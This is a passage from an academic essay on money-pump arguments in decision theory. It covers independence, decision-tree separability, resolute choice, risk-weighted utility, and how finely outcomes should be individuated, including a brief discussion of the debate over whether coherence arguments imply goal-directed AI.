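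Independence can also fail in the other direction, when someone is indifferent between A and B but prefers a lottery containing A to the same lottery with B in its place. To rule this out, Gustafsson needs only one further premise, that a prospect is always preferred to a soured version of itself.

### If chances must count linearly, why not money?

Expected utility theory lets people value money along any curve but requires them to value chances in proportion to their probability. If the reason for the second rule is that traders can profit from anyone who breaks it, this difference looks arbitrary, because traders seem able to profit from people with curved utility too. If one contract pays £1 on heads, another pays £1 on tails, and both trade freely, their prices must add up to £1, so each costs 50p when the market treats the two sides of the coin alike. Anyone who trades at another price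 gives someone else a riskless profit. In his retraction, Armstrong similarly concluded that if many investors priced the contract that pays £1 or £2 at £1.50, a person with curved utility would too.

But the saver can use a market price to decide how to trade and still value risk as she likes. If a single contract is worth 48.751p to her and the price is 50p, she doesn't buy it, and if she already owns one, she sells it and is better off by her own standards. In the same way, a man who can sell his old piano for $500 should not accept $300 for it, even if he would pay someone to take it away. The argument from prices also requires somebody to take the other side of each risk. If everyone in a region earns more in a sunny summer, contracts that pay when it rains will cost more than their average payoff, because everyone wants them as insurance, and the price will reflect how much people dislike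 the risk.

Gustafsson's pump relies on the agent's own preferences, not on market prices. The agent with the millions pays for a ticket she already had, and she loses a dollar however the die and the coin land. Nobody can pump the saver this way. Her expected utility stays at 1 at every step of pengvado's table, and she finishes with the £10 she started with.

Suppose a player in the die game values money along a curve but values chances in proportion to their size. After a throw of one to four, he compares the utility of $1 million with half the utility of $3 million. Before the throw, he multiplies both by two thirds, because each matters only if the die shows one to four. This doesn't change which is larger, so he already wants to make the choice he would make at the second offer, and he has no reason to pay to prevent it.

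Suppose another player values every dollar equally but counts an even chance as 0.3 of a certainty, a two-in-three chance as 0.4 and a one-in-three chance as 0.2. After the throw, she values the certain million at 1 and the coin toss at 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so she takes the million. Before the throw, she values a two-in-three chance of $1 million at 0.4 and a one-in-three chance of $3 million at 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so she wants her later self to refuse the certain million. She still pays the exploiter, even though her utility for money is linear.

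This answer depends on what counts as exploitation. If ending up with less money on average than somebody else counted, the saver and everyone who buys insurance would be exploitable too.

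## Whether judging each choice by what is still open assumes independence

The agent with the millions pays a dollar to keep her ticket because she expects to take the certain million after a lucky throw. Decision-Tree Separability requires her to take the million at that point, since it makes the rationality of a choice depend only on the options still open to her.

Someone who rejects independence may reply that what might have happened does matter. The argument would then start from something she denies. This is the most serious form of the circularity charge, because every pump Gustafsson uses against violations of independence relies on judging each choice by what is still open.

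### From decision trees to independence

A decision tree represents a problem that unfolds over time. At some points the agent makes a choice, at others a chance event occurs, and each branch ends in a result. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice she might face.

In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito retells an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock the agent draws one. If it is orange, she wins a fixed prize. If it is white, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Raiffa asks whether her choice after drawing a white ball would depend on the prize for an orange one, and whether the choice she would announce at 8:55 would differ from the one she would make at 9:05.

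Someone with Allais preferences cannot answer no to both questions. If the orange prize is $1 million, her announcement amounts to a choice between the lotteries L1 and L2, and she announces the certain million. If the orange prize is nothing, it amounts to a choice between L3 and L4, and she announces the gamble. But after a white ball, she has the same two options in both cases. So either her choice at 9:05 depends on a prize she can no longer win, or she departs from what she announced in one of the cases.

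The general argument from trees to independence has three premises:

1. Separability: she chooses at each point as she would if the options still open were all there had ever been.
2. Consistency: she carries out the plan that she judged best at the start.
3. Indifference to order: she does not care whether she chooses before or after chance decides, provided the plans give the same chances of the same results.

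Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. Now suppose she can choose between them only if a die lands on one to four, and gets nothing if it lands on five or six.

1. After a throw of one to four, she has the same two options as in the direct choice. By separability, she takes the million.
2. By consistency, taking the million must also have been the plan she judged best before the throw.
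3. That plan gave her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the rival plan gave her a one-in-three chance of $3 million. By indifference to order, she must rank the two lotteries the same way when she has to choose between them before the throw.

The same steps work for any two prospects, any third one in place of nothing, and any probability, so her preferences satisfy independence.

In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), Hammond turned this reasoning into a theorem. A plain-language summary of the paper, written by the language model Claude and endorsed by Hammond, sets out the theorem's premises. The agent's rule for choosing covers every finite tree, so the proof can use any such tree. The results she may accept depend only on the results she can achieve, however the tree is arranged. And the rule recommends the same choice in the middle of a tree as it would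 if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. If a continuity condition is added, the agents who meet these premises are exactly those who maximise expected utility. In a later version, Hammond derives independence again by considering plans that avoid predictably regrettable consequences.

The terminology can mislead. Hammond gives the name "consequentialism" to the premise about achievable results, while many later writers use it for separability.

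Gustafsson's pump does not assume consistency, since the agent with the millions pays because she expects to depart from the plan she judges best. It does assume separability, in order to predict her later choice. It also assumes indifference to order, because she decides whether to pay by comparing lotteries, regardless of whether she makes a choice of her own in between.

### Risks the agent has already borne

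Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects separability. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote him as saying that judging each choice by what is still open is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". On his view, the agent has consumed a risk that has passed, but that risk can still matter, just as what someone ate for lunch still affects what they want for dinner.

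The agent therefore keeps the closed branches in her calculation. After a throw of one to four, she makes the same comparison as before the throw, between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. She prefers the chance of $3 million, so she turns down the certain million, as she had planned. Since she can predict this, she has no reason to pay the exploiter. Edward McClennen's 1990 book derives the same behaviour using a different formal approach, and Lotito treats the two agents as equivalent.

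The comparison with lunch has a weakness, because the lunch happened and the five or six did not. Machina has to say that running the risk was itself something that happened to her and should still affect her choice.

His best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a coin to either. This already violates independence, which would make her indifferent to the toss as well. She tosses the coin, and Abigail wins. If the mother looked only at what was still open, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and she would have the same reason to toss again after every toss. Any sensible mother gives Abigail the treat because the toss has taken place.

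Gustafsson agrees that the mother should, but denies that she is looking at a closed branch. She cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. If the outcomes are described to include this difference, she can judge the options by what lies ahead. The next section discusses how far such redescription may go. Gul and Lantto also think that the example is about fairness in sharing out something indivisible, and that it matters less for a theory of choice under uncertainty.

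Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a similar case in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, where someone must give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a coin for it. They suggest that a half-chance of the good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, so spreading the chances evenly creates value. They think the same attitude explains why people prefer to bet on known chances in Ellsberg's examples. On their account, an agent who foresees her later choices can justifiably violate independence only if separability or indifference to order fails, and caring about chances for their own sake can make both fail.

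They leave open whether to include chances in the description of outcomes or give up the axiom. Either way, the mother has a reason to take the toss into account, because Benjamin had his chance. The agent with the millions has no one in Benjamin's position, so she needs some other reason why a five or six that never came up should make her turn down a million dollars.

She also has to say how far back to count. She may have risked her savings last year and her life in an operation as a child. If she counts only the die, she needs a reason for starting there. If she counts all her past risks, she will probably behave much like someone who accepts independence. *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* (Border and Segal, 1994) proves that if an agent is consistent by Machina's definition and has preferences that are smooth in the mathematical sense, those preferences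 come arbitrarily close to expected utility after an event of low probability. The choice she still has then affects only a tiny part of the original lottery, and a smooth curve looks almost straight over a tiny stretch. This probably applies to any such agent who counts all her past risks, because nearly everyone's present circumstances are the outcome of many unlikely events.

### Circular or merely valid?

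Separability and independence are different principles, and neither implies the other. As Etchart (2002) notes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms suit situations in which the agent makes every decision before any uncertainty resolves. Separability concerns a choice partway through a decision problem and does not involve mixtures. The agent with the millions satisfies separability when she foresees her later choice and pays, though her preferences violate independence. A man who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence, but he violates separability if he sits through bad films because he has paid for the ticket.

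The charge must therefore be that people who doubt independence have no reason of their own to accept separability, and whether this is true depends on why they doubt independence.

Suppose the agent with the millions does not want to risk ending up with nothing when she can avoid it. After a throw of one to four, she can avoid that risk by taking the million. She therefore has her own reason to make the choice that separability requires, so the argument does not beg the question against her.

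Suppose instead she thinks that the worth of a result depends on the whole lottery it came from, including the results that did not occur. Her reason for violating independence is then also a reason for rejecting separability. The argument is still valid, but it gives her no reason to change her mind. Machina defends this view, but it goes further than a violation of independence requires. The violation shows only that her ranking of her options depends on the other results she still risks, so she has to defend the additional claim that it should also depend on risks she no longer runs.

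Gul and Lantto use a weaker premise. If the agent reaches a choice where every option was already available to her at the start, and one of them is the lottery she judged best then, they require only that choosing it now is acceptable. Her best option is still there and nothing new has appeared, so she can be neither disappointed nor elated. For a consistent agent with continuous preferences who prefers better chances of better prizes, this requirement is equivalent to betweenness, the condition that if she is indifferent between two lotteries, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

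Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the choices that expected utility theory rules out. It still rules out the preferences of the mother, who is indifferent between the children but prefers the toss. An opponent who accepts betweenness can therefore reject independence, but she cannot rank lotteries however she likes.

Others keep separability and question how theorists apply consistency. In Ellsberg's urn, many people choose to bet on red over black but on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". If they learned that the ball was not yellow, both pairs of bets would become a choice between red and black, so it seems they must depart from one of their plans. Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, answers that consistency should apply to the contingencies the agent herself envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. Hill (2020) argues that the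 standard formulation is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict. This weakens the derivation from trees more than the pump, because the exploiter tells his victim in advance what she may learn and what he will offer, which gives her good reason to plan for it.

### Six ways of being resolute

McClennen's alternative to separability is resolute choice, which means following a plan adopted earlier even when one would choose differently without it. Lotito explains it with Hammond's example of a man considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms him. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict. But he knows that once he has started, he will prefer to continue. If he ignores this, he becomes an addict. If he treats his later choice as a fact he cannot change, he never starts. If he is resolute, he starts, stops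 as planned and gets what he wanted most.

A resolute coffee drinker would plan to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump and would keep her cup for free. A resolute agent with the millions would refuse both offers and keep her ticket. But the drug changes what the man wants, while the coffee drinker's preferences stay the same. When she turns down C at the last offer, she acts against a preference she already had when she made the plan.

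Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a plan could hold someone to it.

On the Counter-Preferential Approach, she follows the plan although she prefers not to. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. A defender can say that following the plan still leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason when she adopted the plan. By the last offer, her alternative to keeping A is C, which she prefers to A, and no longer the outcome she would have had without a plan.

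The Revision Approach avoids this conflict by having her change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer wants C. Gustafsson answers that if she can escape only by giving up her original preferences, that suggests something was wrong with them. He responds similarly to evidence that people do not let others pump them indefinitely, saying that those who revise their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. He also objects that refusing with new preferences is a different option from refusing with the old ones, and that the original problem does not contain it. If the option is added and changing her preferences costs the coffee drinker two cents, she will do better to pay the exploiter his one cent.

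Under the Constraint Approach, adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. This doesn't seem to match how people experience planning, since those who stick to a plan could usually have done otherwise. Losing the ability to depart also changes the problem, as when Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Sailing past the Sirens tied up is a different option from sailing past them untied, and again a drawback can make being tied up unattractive.

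McClennen later suggested that a resolute person has a second-order preference for steadfastness, which outweighs her ordinary preferences. Gustafsson replies that the axioms apply to her all-things-considered preferences. If she cares about steadfastness, those preferences already include it, and there is no need for a separate second level.

The Fine-Grained Approach includes in each outcome's description whether the agent kept to her plan. She may prefer C to A but prefer keeping A as planned to taking C in breach of the plan. The original pump may then be impossible, because an outcome described partly by facts about the rest of the decision tree can occur only in trees where those facts hold. Gustafsson objects that she has no reason to care about the plan for its own sake once her reasons for adopting it have lapsed. He objects similarly to a preference for not being money-pumped. Once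 she can no longer keep A for free, she has lost that opportunity whatever she does, so it is a sunk cost. He admits that these restrictions on what a rational person may care about go beyond purely formal decision theory.

A defender of resolute choice can point out that nothing is sunk at the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson answers that once the agent has refused that offer, nobody can pump her any more, so her wish to avoid being pumped no longer affects her choices and she will take B. She already knows this at the first offer, so she should regard A as lost. This reply works only if she cannot count on herself to carry out a plan of refusing, and a resolute agent claims that she can.

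Finally, on the Conservative Approach, she follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. This does not help the coffee drinker, because she prefers C at the last offer. It matters for agents who cannot rank their options, whom a later section discusses.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay responding to Gustafsson's book, objects that his case against resoluteness relies on separability. The objection is fair for the Counter-Preferential and Fine-Grained Approaches, where he says that an earlier reason no longer applies because the options have changed. It is less fair for the Revision and Constraint Approaches. There he objects that the agent has given up the preferences in dispute or has faced a different problem, and someone who thinks that branches that are no longer open still matter can accept both points.

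### A policy chosen in advance

The case for resoluteness is strongest for agents who have a clear ranking of whole plans. The coffee drinker lacks one because her preferences form a cycle, so no cup is best. Someone who violates only independence can have a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, and so can identify the best plan at the start.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends preferences of this kind in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her theory, the agent starts from the worst outcome of a gamble, which she is sure to do at least as well as. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility is:

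REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent weights each improvement by less than its probability. One such agent has r(p) = p² and assigns utilities 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

| Prospect | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L1: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| L2: 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million, 1% nothing | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.990 |
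| L3: 11% $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.11² × 1 | 0.012 |
| L4: 10% $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.10² × 2 | 0.020 |
| Ten chances in eleven of $5 million | (10/11)² × 2 | 1.653 |

She prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which are the Allais preferences. Suppose she owns the certain million, and the exploiter is about to draw from Raiffa's urn. If the ball is white, he will offer her a 10/11 chance of $5 million for her million, unless she pays him a dollar now not to make this offer. She knows that she would accept it. Refusing to pay therefore gives her L2, worth 0.990, while paying leaves her with a million less a dollar, worth almost 1, so she pays to keep a guaranteed million she already owned.

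A policy of refusing both offers gives her the whole million. That is the best available result by her own initial ranking, and it leaves her a dollar better off than paying would, whichever ball she sees. A defender of resoluteness can say that the exploiter profits from her habit of reconsidering, and that nothing is wrong with her attitude to risk.

But once the ball is drawn, she is never glad to have the policy rather than the freedom to exchange. If the ball is orange, she has a million whether or not she planned to refuse the exchange. If it is white, the policy requires her to keep a million when she would much rather have the gamble. She therefore prefers the policy to that freedom only before the draw.

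Other policies have benefits that are easier to identify. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a driver finds a stranded hitchhiker in the desert and will take her to town only if he can tell that she will pay him on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gets her nothing more. A hitchhiker who judges each choice by what is still open would not pay, so the driver leaves her behind. *On Money-Pump Arguments* defends a general approach of this kind, called updatelessness, on which an agent also chooses on behalf of her counterparts in other branches. The paper holds that some problems can be solved only by rejecting separability.

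The hitchhiker's case shows that people can benefit from being disposed to keep to their plans. Someone who accepts separability can grant this and still call the payment in town irrational, just as a mad threat is irrational even when it works. The case also differs from that of the woman with the urn, because the hitchhiker's policy causes the driver to help her, while the exploiter makes the same offers whatever the woman's policy is.

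Choosing by policy also tends to remove the attitude to risk that distinguishes Buchak's agent. Suppose she values each dollar equally and uses p² as before. She would rather have 90 cents than an even chance of $3, which is worth 75 cents to her. A hundred such gambles will very likely total close to $150. If she considers them as one policy, accepting them all is worth about $141 to her, compared with $90 for refusing them all. The more of her life a policy covers, the closer she comes to maximising expected dollars on each small gamble. If she considers each gamble separately, she stays cautious but lacks the policy that protects her from the exploiter.

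Her theory also fails Gul and Lantto's weaker test. She values a gamble with an even chance of $100 at 0.25 × $100, so she is indifferent between it and $25 for certain. Yet a coin toss between these two prospects is worth only $18.75 to her, since it gives her a three-in-four chance of at least $25 and a one-in-four chance of $100. Suppose she can take $25 now or toss a coin. Tails gives her the gamble, and heads lets her choose between the gamble and $25. At the start, her best options are taking $25 and planning to take the gamble however the coin lands, which she ranks equally. If the coin lands heads, she can still have either $25 or the gamble, but to act on her initial ranking she must refuse the $25 because the coin could have landed tails.

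Buchak also cannot easily combine her theory with foresight. Her theory is a rank-dependent model, and *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) finds that if agents with rank-dependent preferences reason backward from their later choices and keep to the same kind of model at each stage, they can depart from expected utility in at most one stage of a tree.

### What each side has to defend

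*On The Independence Axiom* treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and compares the case of independence with the history of geometry, where a non-Euclidean space turned out to describe the universe better than Euclid's flat one. The comparison shows that a theory without the axiom can be coherent, but not that it describes rational choice, because no measurement settles that the way astronomy can help settle the shape of space. The dispute therefore depends on whether the premises about decision trees are believable.

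A defender of the money-pump argument has to make separability plausible without appealing to independence. The best support is that past losses are no reason to keep spending, which people accept for reasons unrelated to lotteries. He must also defend indifference to order against people who care when they learn things or who value having had a chance. An opponent has to explain why an option that is no longer available gives her a reason now, and how far back such reasons go. If she relies on resoluteness, she also has to explain what keeps her to her plan when she would rather abandon it.

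A neutral reader can test their view by imagining that each woman has forgotten what happened earlier. Suppose the mother can't remember whether she has already tossed the coin. She has good reason to ask the children before she hands over the treat, because the answer affects what would be fair. Now suppose the agent with the millions has a choice between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million, but can't remember whether she was offered it directly or only after a lucky throw of a die. On Machina's view, she can't choose until she knows, and it would be worth paying to find out. A reader who would pay has a reason to reject separability, and the pump will not persuade them. A reader who thinks the mother should ask but the agent should simply choose has a reason to accept separability for money, whatever they think about independence.

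## What changes when the argument is stated with a utility function

Some people would hardly notice losing a cent, and few value money linearly. A defender of money-pump arguments can grant this and measure the loss in whatever the agent cares about. A utility function gives each outcome a single number that reflects its taste, its cost and anything else that matters to her. The defender can then object that someone with cyclic preferences gives up utility and gets nothing for it.

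This reply relies on a sound proof that no exploiter can pump a person who has a utility function. But money-pump arguments are criticisms of people with cyclic preferences, who have no utility function.

### Why the pump fails against a utility maximiser

Suppose the coffee drinker has a utility function u and accepts a trade only if it brings her more utility. In the standard pump, the exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. She would accept all three only if

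u(A) < u(C) < u(B) < u(A−)

which requires A− to have more utility than A. But A− is the same cup with a cent less in her purse, and she cares about the cent, so it has less. She must therefore refuse at least one offer. The same reasoning covers any finite number of trades. It also covers trades that leave her utility unchanged, because the numbers still never fall.

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) must be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

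An agent who looks ahead needs a longer proof, because she may accept one trade for the sake of a later one, or pay now to avoid an offer that she expects to take. Starting from the end of the series, we can give each point a value:

1. The value of an outcome is its utility.
2. The value of a choice is the highest value among its options.
3. The value of a chance event is the average of the values it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

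We can check, working backward one point at a time, that no available plan has a higher expected utility than the agent's own. At a choice, she takes the option with the highest value. At a chance event, another plan could do better on average only by doing better on some branch, and the earlier steps have ruled that out. Refusing every offer is one of the available plans, so her plan has at least as much expected utility as that, and she cannot end up with a soured version of what she would have kept.

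The proof holds however utility varies with money, but it relies on the averaging in step 3. Buchak's cautious agent instead weights each improvement by the square of its probability, so the choices she ranks best on each branch may not together form the plan she ranks best, and she pays the exploiter a dollar.

Armstrong's *Money pumping* proves a similar result for someone who trades lottery tickets before and after a draw. Suppose she swaps a ticket that gives her A or B for one that gives her C or D on the same draw, because the new ticket has a higher expected utility. An average can't rise unless one of its terms rises, so either C is better than A or D is better than B. On at least one result of the draw, she is better off than if she had never traded, and no later trade she would accept can undo that gain. Another result may leave her worse off, but the exploiter can't guarantee it.

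### Offers without end

The backward proof needs a last offer. Gustafsson describes an infinite series of offers that seems to pump someone who prefers more money to less. The exploiter keeps offering the coffee drinker more money. She can stop at any time and keep her cup and the money she has collected, but if she accepts every offer, she must return all that money and pay a cent. (The whole series could take a couple of minutes if each offer took half as long as the one before.) Each trade leaves her with more than she had, but accepting them all leaves her with A−. No single trade takes her to A−, so the chain of rising utilities doesn't produce a contradiction.

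If this counted against her preferences, money-pump arguments would wrongly imply that wanting more money is irrational. Gustafsson answers that foresight protects her. Suppose rationality required her to accept every offer. She would then know at the start that accepting the first one leads to A− and refusing it keeps A, so she should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. He also proposes a rule against choosing an option that could lead, through permissible choices, to something worse than anything the alternative could lead to. Under this rule, rationality doesn't even permit her to accept every offer.

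This leaves open where she should stop. No plan is best, because stopping one offer later always brings her more. Gustafsson suggests, only in outline, that she should walk away with A. A policy of stopping after exactly forty offers would seem arbitrary to her once she had accepted forty. If she walks away with A, she misses some free money, but nobody has exploited her.

### Safety without a utility function

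The proof establishes that having a utility function is sufficient for avoiding finite pumps, but leaves open whether it is necessary. Some agents without a utility function might also avoid them.

Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a second bar. Her preferences violate continuity, so no utility function fits them. If one bar has utility 1, two bars have utility 2 and death has utility minus one million, then under expected utility theory she should accept a one-in-two-million chance of death for the second bar. Giving death a lower utility reduces the risk she should accept, but never to zero.

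Yet no finite series of offers can pump her if she ranks prospects by the chance of death and breaks ties by the average number of bars. This ranking covers every pair of prospects and contains no cycles. Replacing one branch of a lottery with a better one always makes the lottery better. The backward proof therefore works for her, using two numbers for each prospect instead of one.

Gustafsson can show only that she is almost exploitable. Suppose she holds two bars along with a tiny chance of death. She would give up the same bite of chocolate to remove that chance whether it is one in a million or one in a trillion. An exploiter can therefore collect a fixed amount of chocolate with almost no risk of having to provide anything. But she gets something in return, so she isn't giving up chocolate for what she could have kept anyway. Gustafsson finds it compelling that a rational person would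 not make such trades, though he allows that this may be less plausible than the principle that a rational person can't be money-pumped.

*Money pumping* claims that a person is safe from the repeatable kind of pump if and only if her preferences are transitive. That would close the gap, but the "only if" depends on completeness, the post's assumption that she ranks every pair of options. Suppose she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, but doesn't find X at least as good as Z. If she ranks every pair, she must prefer Z to X, which closes the cycle. If she doesn't, she may have no ranking of X and Z. The proof also assumes that she considers each trade on its own, but she can avoid the pump by looking ahead to later trades. The next section covers the philosopher Elliott Thornley's criticism of such results, which concerns people who don't rank every pair.

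The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the four axioms as premises, so it doesn't give reasons for accepting them either. The money pumps were supposed to supply those reasons.

The proof is still useful to the argument because, if exploiters could also pump people with utility functions, being open to a pump would be no reason to favor one set of preferences over another.

### Which charges the restatement answers

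Stating the argument in utilities answers the complaint that it assumes value is linear in money. It also avoids Schick's objection about additivity, because the function assigns a single number to everything the agent ends up with, rather than a separate number to each deal.

Gustafsson's argument already had both advantages, because it relies on sourings. The coffee drinker can have views about taste, sugar and money without giving each cup an overall number, and she can still see that A− is A with a cent less. Gustafsson's version therefore assumes less than the one with utilities.

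The version with utilities also describes her loss badly. To say that she "loses utility", a critic must assign numbers to A and A−, but no set of numbers fits all her preferences among the cups. If he picks a function that ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C, although she prefers C to A. He would then be measuring her loss by a standard that overrides one of the preferences in dispute.

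The same problem arises when outcomes are uncertain. Buchak's cautious agent prefers the certain million to the Allais lottery L2, although by her own utilities the million has utility 1 and the lottery averages 1.09. Criticizing her for giving up 0.09 units of utility assumes independence, because it relies on ranking gambles by their average utility, which she denies she should do. The pump with Raiffa's urn is a better argument against her, because there she loses a dollar whichever ball she draws.

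Restating the money-pump argument with a utility function doesn't affect its remaining premises. Someone who rejects Decision-Tree Separability or Preferential Invulnerability when the payment is in cents has the same reasons to reject it when the payment is in chocolate or utility.

### How finely to describe outcomes

Before anyone can assign utilities, they have to decide which outcomes count as the same. In a well-known example, a man choosing a holiday would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

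With three outcomes, his preferences form a cycle. But staying at home means something different to him depending on what he turned down, so he has four outcomes to rank, and a utility function fits them easily:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the only alternative is Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when the only alternative is mountaineering | 0 |

This seems a fair description of what he cares about. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

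The coffee drinker can use the same device to avoid the pump while still preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose she prefers A− to B when those are the only cups on offer, but prefers B to A− when she could have kept A. She then refuses to pay at the start of the Upfront Money Pump, accepts B at the next offer and loses nothing.

If descriptions of outcomes may include anything, they can make any behaviour look consistent. Suppose the dean's candidate assigns utility 1 to "full professorship after three swaps and $60 in bribes" and 0 to everything else. His swaps and bribes then get him the outcome he values most. The concept of a souring also no longer applies, because A− after a payment and A after three refusals differ in their histories as well as by a cent, so they are not "otherwise the same".

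Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo and Katja Grace debated this problem while arguing about whether advanced AI systems would pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. We can give it a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world so far. The creature maximises this function perfectly. We could construct such a function for any creature, so we can't infer anything about how something will behave from the fact that it maximises some utility function. Another reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object in the universe maximises a function of this kind, but distinguishes this from the claim that modelling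 the object that way is a good idea.

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) compares two ways of defining outcomes, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the traveller seems to have paid $150 to end up where he started. If an outcome is the whole history of the world, he may prefer histories in which he makes a round trip, and no series of actions could prove him inconsistent.

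Using momentary states avoids this triviality but excludes ordinary aims. Someone may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Perhaps no single moment will contain enough information to determine whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Another person may want to play a song all the way through, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while wrongly believing that he had played the rest. Momentary states also never exactly recur. The traveller comes home older and with new memories, so strictly speaking he never faces the same outcome twice.

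Ngo concludes that claims about coherent behaviour have content only if we sort outcomes by the features people consider important, and that the formal theorems don't justify any particular way of sorting them. He later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by his general argument. His point about returning home applies less to the Upfront Money Pump, because the coffee drinker never comes back to an earlier holding. But even there, she would have different memories if she paid for A than if she kept it for free.

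### What an agent does and what it prefers

Grace replies that explaining an agent's behaviour with some utility function does not show that the agent has the preferences that function represents. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other have their way. Both cars are standing still, but only the second couple is in conflict, and they will probably settle it in time and drive off.

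Her other example is closer to a money pump. A software assistant offers $5 a week for a gym membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a membership without mornings, though the original $5 membership lacked only the morning classes. If the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes that exact sequence of deals, it has done nothing inconsistent. But if it wants a membership, a better membership and more money, and weights these wants differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money it would rather keep, however an observer might justify its choices.

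This reply works well for money-pump arguments, which begin with preferences. We know the coffee drinker prefers C to A because of its taste. Someone could invent a function that assigns utility 1 to whatever she does, but it would have nothing to do with her reasons.

Grace's reply identifies where an inconsistency lies, but doesn't establish that the agent has reason to remove it. In a note, she writes that it isn't clear to her that a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, but she assumes for the sake of her argument that it should. The money-pump argument can't assume this, because it is supposed to show someone with cyclic preferences what is wrong with having them.

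Her approach suggests a modest limit on redescription, under which two outcomes are distinct only if the agent cares about the difference. A creature that would give fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days is odd, but Grace doesn't count it as incoherent, since the day matters to it. With this limit, the argument still works on a coffee drinker who doesn't care about missed chances. But anyone who sincerely disliked being pumped could escape it without giving up any preference in the cycle.

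### Differences that it is rational to care about

Gustafsson adopts a stricter limit, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. What the agent cares about therefore doesn't settle whether two outcomes are the same. If the day of the week gives nobody a reason to value a red ball more, a red ball on Tuesday is the same outcome as a red ball on Wednesday, and a creature that pays more on Tuesdays is irrational. The philosopher John Broome proposed a similar rule in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, also the source of the holiday example.

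The rule blocks the coffee drinker's escape if she has no reason to care whether she could have kept A. Here Gustafsson relies on his reply to resolute choice, in which he argues that she should already regard the chance to keep A as lost.

Gustafsson also needs the rule to ensure that his pump is possible. Suppose outcomes include the alternatives, and the man choosing a holiday also prefers mountaineering to the outcome "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". His preferences then form a cycle again, since he prefers that outcome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But no exploiter can build a pump for this cycle, because nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and that outcome. If mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative to staying at home.

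Gustafsson replies that the man may rationally care about being a coward, but not about the list of alternatives as such. The outcome is therefore "staying at home without being a coward", and he could face a choice between that and mountaineering if, for example, he had already proved his courage on a harder mountain. If he still prefers mountaineering then, his three preferences form a cycle that an exploiter can use.

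Gustafsson uses the cups of coffee to illustrate a technical objection to the rule. Suppose rationality requires indifference between any two cups that taste the same. Then one lump would be the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, so one would have to be the same as three, although the drinker can taste the difference and may prefer one of them. Gustafsson answers that she can tell one lump from two indirectly, because a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, while a cup with two does not. Rationality therefore permits her to be indifferent between one lump and two but doesn't require it, so they remain separate outcomes.

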